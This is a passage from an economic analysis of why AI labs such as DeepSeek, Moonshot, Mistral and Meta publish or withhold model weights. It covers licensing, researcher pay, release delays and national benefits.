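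Prices on the day the weights came out fit this pattern. Willison found seven hosts offering K3 on OpenRouter that day, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output. A licence fee would discourage discounts, but so would the high cost of running the model. The weights alone take up 1.56 terabytes, so the small hosts that can use K3 without an agreement may not have the machines to run it. One day's prices aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, and hosts often cut prices later.

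If the three cloud firms together sold $1 billion of K3 services a year, a 30% share would bring Moonshot $300 million, as much as its recurring revenue in June. Little of that would necessarily be a gain from openness, because closed labs sell through the same clouds. Amazon, for example, already offers Anthropic's Claude and shares the revenue. Moonshot could have given K3's weights to the three firms under private contracts, and might have got more than 30%, since the firms would have had no other way to obtain the model. Publication adds business from smaller hosts and from developers who try the free weights first. If someone paid Moonshot to withhold the weights from the public but let it license them to cloud firms, Moonshot would keep most of this income.

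Licence fees also have to compensate for customers who would have used Moonshot's API if K3 were closed. Let f be the share of hosts' K3 sales that Moonshot would otherwise have made itself, and m the gross margin on its API. The fee makes up for the lost profit if

$$s > f\,m$$

With a fee of 30% and a margin of 50% (an invented figure), Moonshot gains overall as long as f, the share of the hosts' sales that it would otherwise have made itself, is below 60%. With DeepSeek's margin of 82.9%, the limit would be 36%. This assumes that Moonshot has enough chips to serve these customers and would charge them the same price. While chips are scarce, f is small and almost all of the fee is gain.

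Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open, which is free for many developers, similarly lets Meta charge the largest users. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI lab, has said that small users will later scale up, which would make the free licence a long trial period. Meta profits from this only if a start-up becomes large and is still using Muse when it does. Suppose that 10,000 start-ups adopt the model and one in 500 grows large enough to pay within three years. If half of those 20 have switched to another model by then, the remaining ten would bring in $20 million a year at $2 million each. Developers have tended to change model families within about two years, so more than half may have switched.

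### Mistral and customers who want their own copy

Mistral, a Paris lab founded in 2023, became known for small models that anyone could use for free. It has since combined free and paid models in several ways. Researchers could download Mistral Large 2 in 2024, but companies needed a paid licence to use it commercially. In 2025 Mistral released Medium 3 without publishing its weights, though business customers could arrange to run it on their own machines. In October 2026 it published the weights of Large 4.

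Many of Mistral's customers are companies and public bodies that don't want to send confidential data to an American firm's API. They pay Mistral to install a model on systems they control, adapt it to their work and keep it running. The shipping company CMA CGM agreed in 2025 to spend €100 million with Mistral over five years. France's armed forces ministry has a framework agreement that lets its services use Mistral's models on French-controlled machines. This work resembles consulting, and a host that only runs the published weights for less can't easily replace it.

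Mistral's annualized revenue reportedly passed $400 million in early 2026, up from about $20 million a year earlier. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of €11.7 billion, including €1.3 billion from ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking equipment.

Free downloads can't explain much of that growth, because Mistral's sales took off after most open-model developers had moved to other model families. Its early free models made it famous, which must have helped it attract its first customers and investors. But a ministry that needs a European supplier would probably buy from Mistral even if its models were closed.

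Medium 3 also shows that a customer can have its own copy of a model whose weights are not public. Publishing the weights gives customers some extra security, because they can test the model before signing and hire another firm to maintain it if Mistral fails. If a tenth of Mistral's revenue depended on that security, publication would be worth about $40 million a year at the early 2026 rate, before costs. The true share could be much higher or lower. Lost bids would help estimate it, since Mistral's sales staff presumably know how often a customer insisted on published weights and how often a private copy was enough.

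### Cheaper capital

DeepSeek took no outside money until 2026. In its first round it raised just over 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion) at a valuation of 367.5 billion yuan ($54.3 billion) before the new money, according to Sinocism (2026). Liang put in 20 billion yuan himself. The news site 36Kr's English translation appears to make these yuan sums ten times too large. Chinese counts large amounts in units of 100 million, so a translator can easily turn 500 such units into 500 billion. The Chinese text, 腾讯科技's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*, has the smaller figures. The exact valuation remains uncertain because Beliūnas cites a regulatory filing that put it at about $52 billion after the investment, which is below Sinocism's figure for before it.

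Investors soon offered more. By mid-July DeepSeek was seeking a valuation of $71 billion (Dina, 2026, *DeepSeek IPO looms as it chases a $71bn valuation*). Its second round closed in October after raising $15 billion, almost twice the target (TechNode, 2026, *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO*). Liang had already told the first investors that his strongest models would be open, and his remarks had circulated widely on the Chinese internet since July. Investors evidently accepted this openness, although they might have paid even more if DeepSeek had planned to close its models.

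A higher valuation lets a lab raise the same money by selling a smaller stake. On Sinocism's figures, DeepSeek's first investors got about 12.0% of the company for 50 billion yuan. If they had valued a closed DeepSeek at 10% less, they would have got 13.1%. But if both valuations were accurate, the difference isn't a further benefit of openness, because the investors would have got a larger share of a less valuable company.

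Better access to capital is a separate gain if investors overpay, or if the lab can profitably use money it couldn't otherwise have raised. Moonshot was turning subscribers away because it lacked chips. At Liang's ten-month payback, $100 million spent on machines would bring in $120 million a year, so a lab with customers waiting could gain a lot by raising money a few months sooner. The gain is smaller if the lab can't buy the chips at any price, a risk Chinese labs face under American export controls.

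It is hard to tell how much of these valuations comes from openness, because DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai all publish weights and there is no similar closed start-up in China to compare them with. Moonshot's valuation rose about eightfold between the end of 2025 and July 2026, but the company published weights throughout, so openness alone can't explain the rise. Better models, faster sales and general enthusiasm for Chinese AI are likelier causes.

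Current revenue explains little of the valuations either. In July, Moonshot's valuation was about 117 times its recurring revenue, and DeepSeek was seeking one of 140 to 180 times its annualized revenue. Investors are paying for income they expect from later models. A promise to stop publishing could therefore cost the owners far more than the sales it affects today. If it made investors value Moonshot just 1% lower, the owners would lose about $500 million at October's valuation, more than the company's recurring revenue in June. If investors instead thought a closed Moonshot could charge more, the promise would raise the valuation, and the owners might ask for very little in return.

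## Recruiting and keeping researchers

Liang Wenfeng thinks openness helps DeepSeek with staffing, and an offer that replaced all of the company's lost sales would not cover that benefit. If researchers prefer to work at a lab that publishes its models, they may accept lower pay or stay longer, and either would save the lab money.

Researchers could prefer open release for selfish reasons. Anyone can test a published model, so the people who built it get credit from their peers and have something to show their next employer. Chinese labs set an ordinary researcher's pay largely by their best-known papers and main projects, according to 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*. Other researchers believe that science should be shared. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) reports both motives, based on interviews with members of 14 open language-model projects. One interviewee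 said that academics get more citations for open work, which helps their careers. Several projects began because researchers wanted to recreate OpenAI's closed models in public. But the interviewees had all chosen open projects, so the interviews don't show how common these motives are among researchers generally.

### Liang's argument

ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates a July 2024 interview in which Liang was asked how DeepSeek could protect its innovations if it gave them away. He replied that its protection was the team and the know-how its members built up together. He said DeepSeek lost nothing by publishing, and that researchers get a great sense of accomplishment when others follow their work. He called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said it earned the company respect and made it more attractive. He also said DeepSeek would not become closed.

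In the leaked transcript of his 2026 meeting with investors, Liang called a stable team DeepSeek's core interest. If he meant it, a deal that drove away a few important researchers could leave DeepSeek worse off even if the payment covered all its lost revenue.

DeepSeek offers its staff more than openness, though. Asked in the 2024 interview how it remained the first choice for top researchers, Liang said that it was tackling the hardest problems. Anyone on the team could use its chips without approval. Managers now try to limit required tasks to half of working time and let people spend the rest on their own projects, as ChinaTalk reports from the transcript. DeepSeek could offer all of this without releasing its weights. Liang also opposes glorifying individual researchers, so they may get less personal credit from DeepSeek's releases than one would expect from the general argument.

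### The pay cut that researchers accept

A lab's yearly saving on staff is roughly

$$S = d\,n\,w + (\ell_A-\ell_O)\,n\,D$$

Here n is the number of researchers, w is the average pay they would get if the lab chose its best alternative to open release, and d is the fraction of that pay they give up for openness. The shares of researchers who leave each year are ℓ_A under the alternative and ℓ_O under open release, and D is what each departure costs the lab. The more the lab cuts pay, the less it gains from retention. If it cuts pay by as much as its researchers will tolerate, the job is no better to them than a rival's, and as many will leave as under the alternative. So d has to be the discount the lab actually takes, not the largest one its researchers would accept.

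The best-known estimate of such a discount comes from Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* A simple comparison of wages at firms that allow publishing and firms that forbid it would be misleading, because the best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom. Stern, an economist, therefore looked at postdoctoral biologists who had several job offers and compared the offers that each person received. In simplified form, he estimated

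$$\ln w_{ij} = a_i - b\,S_{ij} + \dots$$

where w_ij is the pay in job offer j to scientist i, and S_ij measures how far that job would let the scientist take part in open science, for example by publishing. The term a_i captures whatever raises all of that person's offers, such as ability, and b is the discount. Stern found that jobs with more science paid less, and the usual summary of his result is a discount of about 25% for permission to publish. The finding held when he left out academic jobs, but it depended critically on including a_i.

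Later work challenged the idea that scientists in general will accept lower pay to publish. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates about the pay they would want in jobs with and without publishing. The median candidate wanted 18% more to take a job that didn't allow it, as Harvard Business Review (2015) reports. That is a discount of about 15% from the higher wage, which is how d is measured. But 24% of candidates put no value on publishing. Among those most likely to go into industrial research, more than a third would give it up for no extra pay, while some others would hardly give it up for any amount.

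Candidates who rated their own ability highly or trained at top institutions wanted more money to give up publishing. They also cost more to hire when the firm allowed publishing. An open lab may therefore be able to hire a strong researcher for less than a closed lab would have to pay, but it should still expect to pay a high salary.

Researchers' preferences also affect where they work. Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, suggest that a secretive firm can avoid paying much extra by hiring scientists who care little about publishing, though in their survey of 1,400 junior life scientists these tended to be the less able ones. Many researchers at a lab like DeepSeek joined knowing that it published everything, so they probably care more about openness than the median candidate does. If the lab became closed, the raise needed to keep them could be larger than the amount it had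 saved on their pay by being open, since it can't easily tell who needs the raise and may have to give it to everyone.

Evidence from software suggests a smaller discount. *Paying to Program?* (Tambe, Ye and Cappelli, 2019) found that information technology workers accept lower pay to work with new systems, mainly because they learn skills that raise their later pay. The study covered more than 50,000 workers and compared their current wages with the wages that would persuade them to move. The think tank ITIF (2019) puts the pay cut between 2% and 4%. Closed labs can also offer work with new systems, and those with more chips and better models can probably offer more of it.

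### An illustrative calculation

Suppose a lab has 200 researchers and would have to pay them an average of $1 million a year, or $200 million in total, if its models were closed. If open release lets it pay them 10% to 25% less, it saves $20 million to $50 million a year.

Average pay of $1 million is realistic for a leading American lab. Salaries for research scientists at Meta ranged from $305,000 to $581,000 in 2025, and stock and bonuses can double or triple the total, according to Fortune (2025). *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026) puts Anthropic's staff costs at more than $100,000 per person per month. Ordinary researchers at Chinese labs earn less, typically 2 million to 3 million yuan ($300,000 to $440,000) a year, according to 智能涌现. With average pay of $400,000, the saving would be $8 million or $20 million.

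If openness also reduced the number of researchers who leave each year from 40 to 30, and each departure cost $1 million in recruiting and lost work, the lab would save another $10 million a year. Losing a few particular people would cost much more. One headhunter told 智能涌现 that only about 200 people in China can lead a large training run, and a single full experiment can cost 100 million yuan, or about $15 million. If the person who remembers why an earlier run failed goes to a rival, the lab may spend that much again repeating the mistake.

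Zhou Chang, who had led work on multimodal models at Alibaba, left for ByteDance in 2024 despite Alibaba's open releases, and contributed to ByteDance's successful Seedance video model. This year a core contributor to Z.ai's GLM-4.5 joined Moonshot, which also publishes weights. A lab's openness gives staff no reason to prefer it over equally open rivals, although stopping open releases could still give them a reason to leave.

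Public credit can also help rivals decide whom to hire. INSEAD Knowledge describes research in which firms that disclosed more early-stage research lost more top executives. If the same is true of researchers, open release could increase departures, which would make the second part of the formula negative.

### What money can buy

These discounts are small next to the offers that star researchers receive. In 2025, Meta hired Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had worked at the Allen Institute for AI, for a reported $250 million over four years (Axios, *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg*, 2025). That is $62.5 million a year, more than the lab in the example saves on all 200 researchers at a 25% discount. Deitke left the Allen Institute even though it releases some of the most open models anywhere.

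The Japan Times reports that Ruoming Pang, who ran Apple's AI models team, went to Meta for a package worth more than $200 million over several years, which Apple didn't try to match. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, turned down a package from Meta that the Wall Street Journal valued at up to $1.5 billion over at least six years, a figure Meta disputes. He joined Meta a few months later, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Such packages are mostly stock, so their final value depends on Meta's share price.

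Closed labs have also hired very well. In 2026 Anthropic recruited Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, and John Jumper, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AlphaFold at Google (新智元, *Anthropic CEO急了*, 2026). OpenAI engineers were eight times as likely to move to Anthropic as Anthropic engineers were to move to OpenAI, according to figures from the data firm SignalFire (cited in 钟, *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能*, 2026). Both companies keep their flagship models closed, so openness can't explain the difference.

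宁 (2026), in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, cites data in which Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150% in a year, while Meta hired 778 research scientists and lost 785. The median Anthropic researcher had been there for only 0.8 years, but this doesn't mean that people leave quickly, because after growth of 150%, at least 60% of the staff must have arrived within the past year.

Pay explains part of Anthropic's success in recruiting and keeping researchers, and their belief in its mission may also help. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI’s biggest salaries* puts its pay at the top of the industry. Eastern Eye reports that when Meta offered Anthropic's staff packages worth tens of millions of dollars, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match them, and many people stayed anyway. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Anthropic now asks job candidates whether they would put its mission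 ahead of its future share price. Researchers can evidently feel loyal to a lab that keeps its weights closed. A lab with weaker models and fewer chips might find it harder to inspire this loyalty, and so gain more from open release.

### Papers and code without weights

Apple tried to solve a recruiting problem without giving away any models. In 2015, academics blamed its secrecy for keeping good AI researchers away. Trevor Darrell, who managed a machine-learning centre at Berkeley, said that top students cared most about being able to keep publishing and stay part of the scientific community, according to Bloomberg's *Apple’s Secrecy Hurts Its AI Software Development* (2015). SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research* (2016) reports that Apple announced in December 2016 that it would publish some of its AI research and work more with academics to attract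 and keep talent.

Stern, and later Sauermann and Roach, estimated the wage discounts researchers accept for being able to publish their results, so their estimates are little help in working out what releasing weights would add. DeepSeek's best-known invention as of 2024, multi-head latent attention, began as one young researcher's idea. It reduces a model's memory use to between 5% and 13% of what the common design needs. Other labs could adopt the method from DeepSeek's paper, so he would have had the satisfaction of seeing others follow him even if DeepSeek had kept the model closed.

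Open weights let outsiders check a paper's claims and build on the model, which brings its makers more attention. But for people who believe in open science, weights alone aren't enough. An Ant Group researcher interviewed for *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* said R1 had motivated the team to reproduce DeepSeek's results and share the data and training software, because DeepSeek had published neither.

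If publishing papers and code would secure three quarters of the pay discount (an invented but plausible share), weights would account for only $5 million to $12.5 million a year in the example with average pay of $1 million. A survey could replace that guess by asking AI researchers what pay they would need for otherwise identical jobs at labs that publish papers, code, weights or nothing. A lab that now publishes little might not want to release papers and code instead of weights, because rivals can learn more from a detailed paper than from the weights. DeepSeek already publishes papers, so it would give up nothing extra by continuing.

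### Convictions about openness

A researcher who publishes to get a better job can accept a raise instead, but one who thinks AI should belong to everyone may see that raise as a bribe. In a 2014 study based on a survey of life scientists, Sauermann and Roach found that people's reasons for publishing helped to predict how much extra pay they would need to give it up, possibly because money makes up for some of those reasons better than others. Almost no sum would have persuaded some of the PhD candidates surveyed.

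The average raise needed to keep researchers at a lab that closes its models is misleading if some would leave whatever they were paid. If 199 researchers would each accept another $100,000 a year and one would refuse any sum, the average is infinite, even though the lab could close its models for about $20 million a year and one resignation. It is more useful to know how many people would leave after a given raise, and who they are. A lab can replace five ordinary researchers, but if those five run its training, its managers may turn down an offer that looks generous.

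The founder's convictions matter even more, because the founder decides whether to accept payment for closing the models. Liang defended openness in both 2024 and 2026, and he has invested heavily in DeepSeek. If he would refuse any amount, the savings on staff and the lost API income don't affect the outcome. But Tulloch refused a fortune before joining Meta, and Mistral closed some of its models after making its name with open ones. Nobody is known to have offered Liang a large sum to withhold weights, so we can't tell from his statements whether he would accept a large enough offer.

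## What open release gives up, and why labs delay it

A lab gives something up when it publishes a model's weights, even if its founder believes in openness. Some API customers leave for other hosts, rivals build on the lab's work, and the lab must spend extra effort making the weights safe for strangers to use. It also can't take the weights back if it later regrets publishing them.

### What publishing costs

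When a lab releases a model's weights, it loses API income because some customers leave and those who stay may pay less. In an invented example, a lab sells 10 trillion tokens a month at $3 per million and spends $1 per million to run the model, for a monthly profit of $20 million. After the release, customers who bought 30% of the tokens move to other hosts, and competition lowers the lab's price to $2.50 per million. Its monthly profit falls by $9.5 million to $10.5 million, with $6 million of the loss due to departing customers and $3.5 million due to the lower price.

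Hosts are big enough to take that much business. One of them, Fireworks, was handling 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. But the price may not fall at once, as the first hosts' prices for Kimi K3 showed. Licence fees can also make up for some of the lost sales.

Kimi K3 also shows how publishing weights can help rivals. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, with much more computing than before. By Raschka's measure, K3 was 95 days behind the closed leaders when its weights came out, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind. Any rival with enough chips and skill could have started from the same weights in July. Some labs don't mind this. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that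 Alexandr Wang expects Chinese developers to use Meta's model and welcomes it.

Safety work can make a model less useful. A closed lab can leave a dangerous skill in its model and block harmful requests at the API, but an open lab has to weaken the skill in the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot left hacking material out of the model's training data, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so customers still got a large improvement. But companies that pay for the API to test their own security presumably get the weakened model too.

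Legal risk is harder to price. The European Commission can fine an AI company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or $6 billion for a company with $200 billion in revenue. Closed models carry this risk too, so only the extra risk from openness counts. Openness probably adds some, because a lab can't correct a model that people have already downloaded. If it raised the yearly chance of a full fine by a tenth of a percentage point, the expected cost to that company would be $6 million a year. European law exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but Kitson notes that the exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risks, so it probably won't apply to the strongest ones.

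Publishing also ends the lab's freedom to choose later. Suppose a lab would gain 110 by publishing today and either 80 or 140, with equal chances, by staying closed. Both options are worth 110 on average. But if the lab waits a few months, it may learn which gain to expect from staying closed. If it does, and closed sales are going badly, it can still publish late and gain, say, 100. If they are going well, it can stay closed and gain 140. Waiting would then be worth 120 on average, 10 more than publishing today.

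### Habibi's model of the choice

Mahyar Habibi, an economist at Bocconi University, puts this one-way decision at the centre of *Open Sourcing GPTs*. A firm owns an AI model of quality q, and a free model of quality q_B is available to everyone. The firm also owns some of the applications that could use AI, as Meta owns Facebook and Instagram. In each period, it can publish its model for good or keep it closed and decide again in the next period. Publishing is worth

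$$V^O(q) = \max_{K}\left[\Pi(q,K) + \beta V^O(q + \psi K + \varphi K_{\text{out}})\right]$$

and keeping the model closed is worth

$$V^C(q,q_B) = \max_{K,P}\left[\Pi(q,K) + P\,D(q,q_B,P) + \beta\max\{V^O(q'),\,V^C(q',q'_B)\}\right]$$

where q′ = q + ψK and q′_B = q_B + φK_B.

Π is the profit from the firm's own applications, K is the computing the firm puts into them, and β is the discount factor. P is the API price and D is the demand for access. Using a model improves it. Each unit of the firm's own computing adds ψ to quality, and each unit of outsiders' computing adds φ. K_out is the computing that outsiders put into the firm's model if it is open, and K_B is the computing they put into the free model if the firm's model is closed.

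If one firm publishes its model's weights and a rival keeps its own closed, outsiders help improve the published model, which makes the publisher's applications more profitable. The rival earns API income and can still publish later, but some outsiders use and improve the free model instead.

API income depends on how far the firm's model is ahead of the free one. If the firm sets the price that brings in the most money this period, the paper's demand equation implies that its API income is proportional to

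$$q^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)} - q_B^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}$$

where α, which is 0.45 in the paper's examples, controls how quickly the returns to computing diminish. With the free model at 100, a firm whose model is also at 100 can't charge anything. Raising the firm's quality from 110 to 120 almost doubles its API income.

This leads to the paper's main prediction, that the firm publishes if its lead is below some threshold and otherwise stays closed. A firm that expects to stay closed also charges less than the price that would earn the most this period, because each customer it drives away helps improve the free rival.

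Mid-sized firms are willing to publish with the largest leads. A small firm has few uses for the model that could benefit from outsiders' improvements, while a very large one can improve the model well enough alone. Even the biggest technology companies may be in the middle group, because AI has so many uses. In patent applications from 2019 to 2023, IBM's work on text generation covered about 25% of the technical categories that appear in such applications, compared with 13% for Google, 12% for Microsoft and 11% for Meta.

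Habibi chose the numbers for illustration, so the paper doesn't estimate how large the threshold is. Habibi's model also leaves out competition between applications, so a rival can't use the published AI model to take the firm's customers, and the only cost of publishing is lost API income. Including that competition would lower the threshold. Including income from hosting or licensing the open model, which is also left out, would raise it.

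### Testing the prediction

Habibi tests the prediction on 86 models from a Stanford database, using scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The regression is

$$y_i = a + b\,(Q_i - Q^*_O) + cX_i + \varepsilon_i$$

where y_i is 1 if the lab published model i and 0 if it didn't, Q_i is the model's score, and Q*_O is the score of the best open model at the time. X_i covers other facts, such as whether the lab is a company.

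The estimate of b is between −0.010 and −0.011, so a lead 10 points larger goes with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance of publication. Once the regression includes the lead, the score itself makes no difference. Companies are 14 to 18 percentage points less likely to publish than other organisations. But Google, Meta and Microsoft are 21 percentage points more likely to publish than other companies, which makes them about as open as non-profit labs.

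This result is a correlation, and the 86 decisions behind it aren't independent. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made most of the strongest closed models in the data, so the estimate may partly reflect whatever else led those three to keep models closed. Also, only some models had scores, probably the better ones.

Habibi also looks for evidence that outsiders do help. After Meta shared the first LLaMA in February 2023, activity by about 6,400 language-model researchers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, rose by 40% to 140% compared with that of about 4,800 programmers working on unrelated projects, depending on the method and period. The researchers' activity had already been growing faster than the other programmers' before the release, and OpenAI launched GPT-4 less than three weeks after it, though the rise also appears in data that stop before GPT-4. Habibi left out Meta's own employees,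 so the extra work came from outsiders. This doesn't show how much of the work was useful to Meta, since its rivals could read the same public code.

### Labs that keep their best model closed

OpenAI's releases in August 2025 fit Habibi's prediction. Epoch AI scores gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published on 5 August, at 140.8 on its capability index. Two days later OpenAI began selling GPT-5, which scores 150.0. The open model was about level with GPT-5 nano, the smallest GPT-5 model. Alibaba had already published a Qwen3 model that scores 145.8, so customers who wanted a strong free model probably had a better one than gpt-oss. The margins of error overlap, but OpenAI is unlikely to have had a valuable lead to protect in that part of the market.

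Meta's decisions fit this pattern too. Muse Spark scored 155.1 when Meta launched it as a closed model in April 2026. The best model Moonshot had published by the end of that month, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6. When Meta released the weights of version 1.2 in October, Kimi K3's weights had been out for almost three months. Meta called its release the most capable open model from the United States, which suggests the model was no longer ahead of Chinese open models.

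Meta still keeps a stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed. According to Kitson, Wang says Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons. Meta hasn't published performance data for Wonder, so outsiders can't measure its lead. Even if they could, the lead wouldn't show whether Meta's motive was profit or security, because a stronger model is usually both more profitable to sell and more dangerous to publish. The motive matters to anyone paying labs to keep models closed, because a lab concerned about security would do so without being paid, even after rivals had caught up.

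Alibaba fits the prediction less well. It kept Qwen3-Max closed in September 2025, although Epoch AI scores that model at 144.9, slightly below the Qwen3 model it had released openly in July. The comparison may be unfair, because the score has a wide margin of error and the version Epoch tested doesn't reason at length before answering. But Alibaba also sold Qwen 3.6 Plus only through an API in April 2026. It later published its largest Qwen3.8 model with limits on commercial use, then kept Qwen4-Max closed.

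Closing Qwen4-Max was therefore less of a policy change than it seemed, and is weaker evidence that Alibaba's gain from openness had fallen. Alibaba may decide model by model. Its cloud business gives it a reason to keep the largest models closed, because few customers could run them on their own machines and most would have to rent them from a cloud provider.

### What a release delay reveals

Between publishing at once and never publishing, a lab can sell a model alone for a while first.

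| Model | Launch | Weights published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 11 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October 2026 | 4 November 2026 | 12 days |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 5 August 2026 | 15 October 2026 | 71 days |

If a lab could release a model's weights on the first day but waits, it must expect another day of exclusive sales to be worth more than releasing the weights a day earlier. It releases them when it no longer expects this. The delay therefore shows how long the lab valued exclusive sales more than release, but not by how much.

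It also shows that something changed in the meantime. If the value of exclusive sales and the value of openness fell at the same rate, whichever was larger on the first day would stay larger, and the lab would publish either immediately or never. Suppose instead that a day of openness is always worth g, while a day of exclusive sales is worth e_0 at first and loses half its value every h days. The best delay is then

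$$d = h\,\log_2\frac{e_0}{g}$$

If the value of exclusive sales halves every six months (h), a delay of 11 days implies that exclusive sales were worth only 4% more than openness on the first day, and a delay of 71 days implies 31% more. But if most customers arrive soon after launch, so that the value halves every two weeks, the same 11-day delay implies 72% more. Choosing between such figures, and so using a delay as evidence, requires the lab's daily sales.

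Moonshot probably had little money at stake. Its recurring revenue in June was $300 million a year, or about $9 million for 11 days, and much of that would have continued after the weights came out. Its shortage of chips after K3's launch made being the only seller worth even less.

Moonshot may have needed the time for other work, since K3 had a new architecture and hosts had to adapt their software before they could run it. That can't be the whole explanation, because K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3 and its weights took a day longer. Moonshot also set both dates in advance. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a page on Hugging Face, counted down to the release, and 1,821 people had signed up for an email by the last day. A fixed date suggests that Moonshot was following a routine more than responding to sales. It also reduces what Moonshot loses by waiting, because developers who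 know that the weights are coming can start planning to use them.

Meta's 71 days are harder to interpret, because they may include the open version's extra safety training and the work of adapting it to different chips. If that work took 50 days, only the last 21 are evidence about the value of exclusive sales. If it took all 71, Meta may have wanted to publish at once. Meta's records should include the date the weights were ready, which would settle this.

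Anyone paying a lab to delay open release also needs to know how long the lab would have waited anyway. If Meta would have released its next model's weights 71 days after launch, a 90-day delay adds only 19 days. If Moonshot would have waited 12 days, the same delay adds 78.

### How fast a model loses value

How much a lab loses by delaying longer depends on how quickly the model becomes outdated. One measure of this is how long open models take to match a closed one, because customers then have a free alternative. For each major open release, Raschka measures the time from the day a closed model first reached the same score to the day the open weights came out.

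| Open model | Days behind when published |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

Part of this lag is the labs' own choice. If Moonshot had released K3.1 Pro's weights on the day it began selling the model, the lag would have been 52 days instead of 64.

Other measures give similar or longer lags. Epoch AI's average of four months is up from its earlier estimate of three. Mozilla finds a lag of 4.4 months in the length of tasks models can complete. It also finds that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and 5.5 months for closed ones, so the lag should shrink if both trends continue. The lag is longer for some skills. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on security tasks, where a closed model should keep its value for longer.

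A closed model keeps some of its value when an open one catches up. Interconnects AI observes that many people still pay for the most capable model, while the cost of any particular task falls steeply once an open model can do it. Prices give a rough idea of how fast a model's value falls. In September 2026 the best open model was three points behind the closed leader and cost 60% as much, according to Mozilla. If a lag of three to four months reduces a model's price to 60%, the price halves in about four to five and a half months. Some of the discount has other causes, such as competition among hosts, so the true decline may be slower, and six months is a reasonable round figure for the halving time.

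In the earlier example, now measured in dollars, the invented lab's model is worth $120 million if published at once and $100 million if kept closed. If both values halve every six months, a share 1 − 2^(−d/6) of the model's value arrives in the first d months. A lab that sells the model through its API during the delay loses that share of the $20 million net gain from publishing at once.

| Delay | Share of value that arrives during the delay | Cost if the lab sells by API meanwhile | Cost if adoption benefits fade faster | Cost if the lab can't sell the model meanwhile |
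|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 29% | $6 million | $16 million | $35 million |
| 6 months | 50% | $10 million | $20 million | $60 million |
| 12 months | 75% | $15 million | $20 million | $90 million |

The fourth column allows for developers' preference for new models. Wider adoption accounted for $50 million of the $120 million, and here that part halves with every three months of delay, so only $25 million of it is left after three months. After about four and a half months, what is left no longer makes up for the API sales the lab would lose by publishing, so the lab is better off keeping the model closed for good. Its loss then stops growing at $20 million, its entire net gain. Buying a six-month delay from this lab would therefore cost as much as buying a permanent one, and the lab would have no reason to publish when the six months were over.

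## National prestige and cheaper AI at home

A lab that agrees to withhold its weights may still need its government's consent, and the government counts benefits that the lab can't sell. When Moonshot publishes a model, a hospital in Chengdu can run it without paying Moonshot. The hospital's saving is a gain to China, but it doesn't appear in Moonshot's accounts. China also benefits if foreigners come to think more highly of its technology, and Moonshot can't charge for that either.

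A state's net gain is roughly

$$N_{\text{state}} = N_{\text{lab}} + U - R + P + F$$

N_lab is the lab's net gain, and U is what the release saves other users in the country. R is the profit other domestic firms lose when those users stop paying them. P is the value of prestige, and F the value of influence over foreign users. As before, each term is the difference between open release and the best alternative.

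R can cancel much of U. If a French bank saves €1 million by replacing an American closed model with a free one, France gains the whole million. If an American bank does the same, the United States gains much less, because an American lab loses the sale. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, so much of what Chinese users save would otherwise have gone to Chinese firms. Cheaper AI also leads people to use more of it, and the benefit of that extra use doesn't come at another firm's expense.

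### What open models save their users

*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) gives the best-known estimate of users' savings. It uses prices and token counts from OpenRouter between May and September 2025, when the platform handled just under 1% of the world market for API access. Closed models accounted for about 80% of the tokens and 96% of the revenue. Closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models, which scored about 90% as well on a test of graduate-level science.

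For each week from June to August, Nagle and Yue looked for closed models that some open model beat on both price and benchmark score. Qwen 235B, for example, did better than GPT-4.1 on science and coding questions at about a tenth of the price. They simulated moving all users of each such closed model to a better open one. Total spending fell by between 57% and 80%, depending on the benchmark and on whether users chose the strongest, cheapest or best-value replacement. They applied the median of 70.6% to a world market of $35.1 billion and estimated possible savings of $24.8 billion for 2025.

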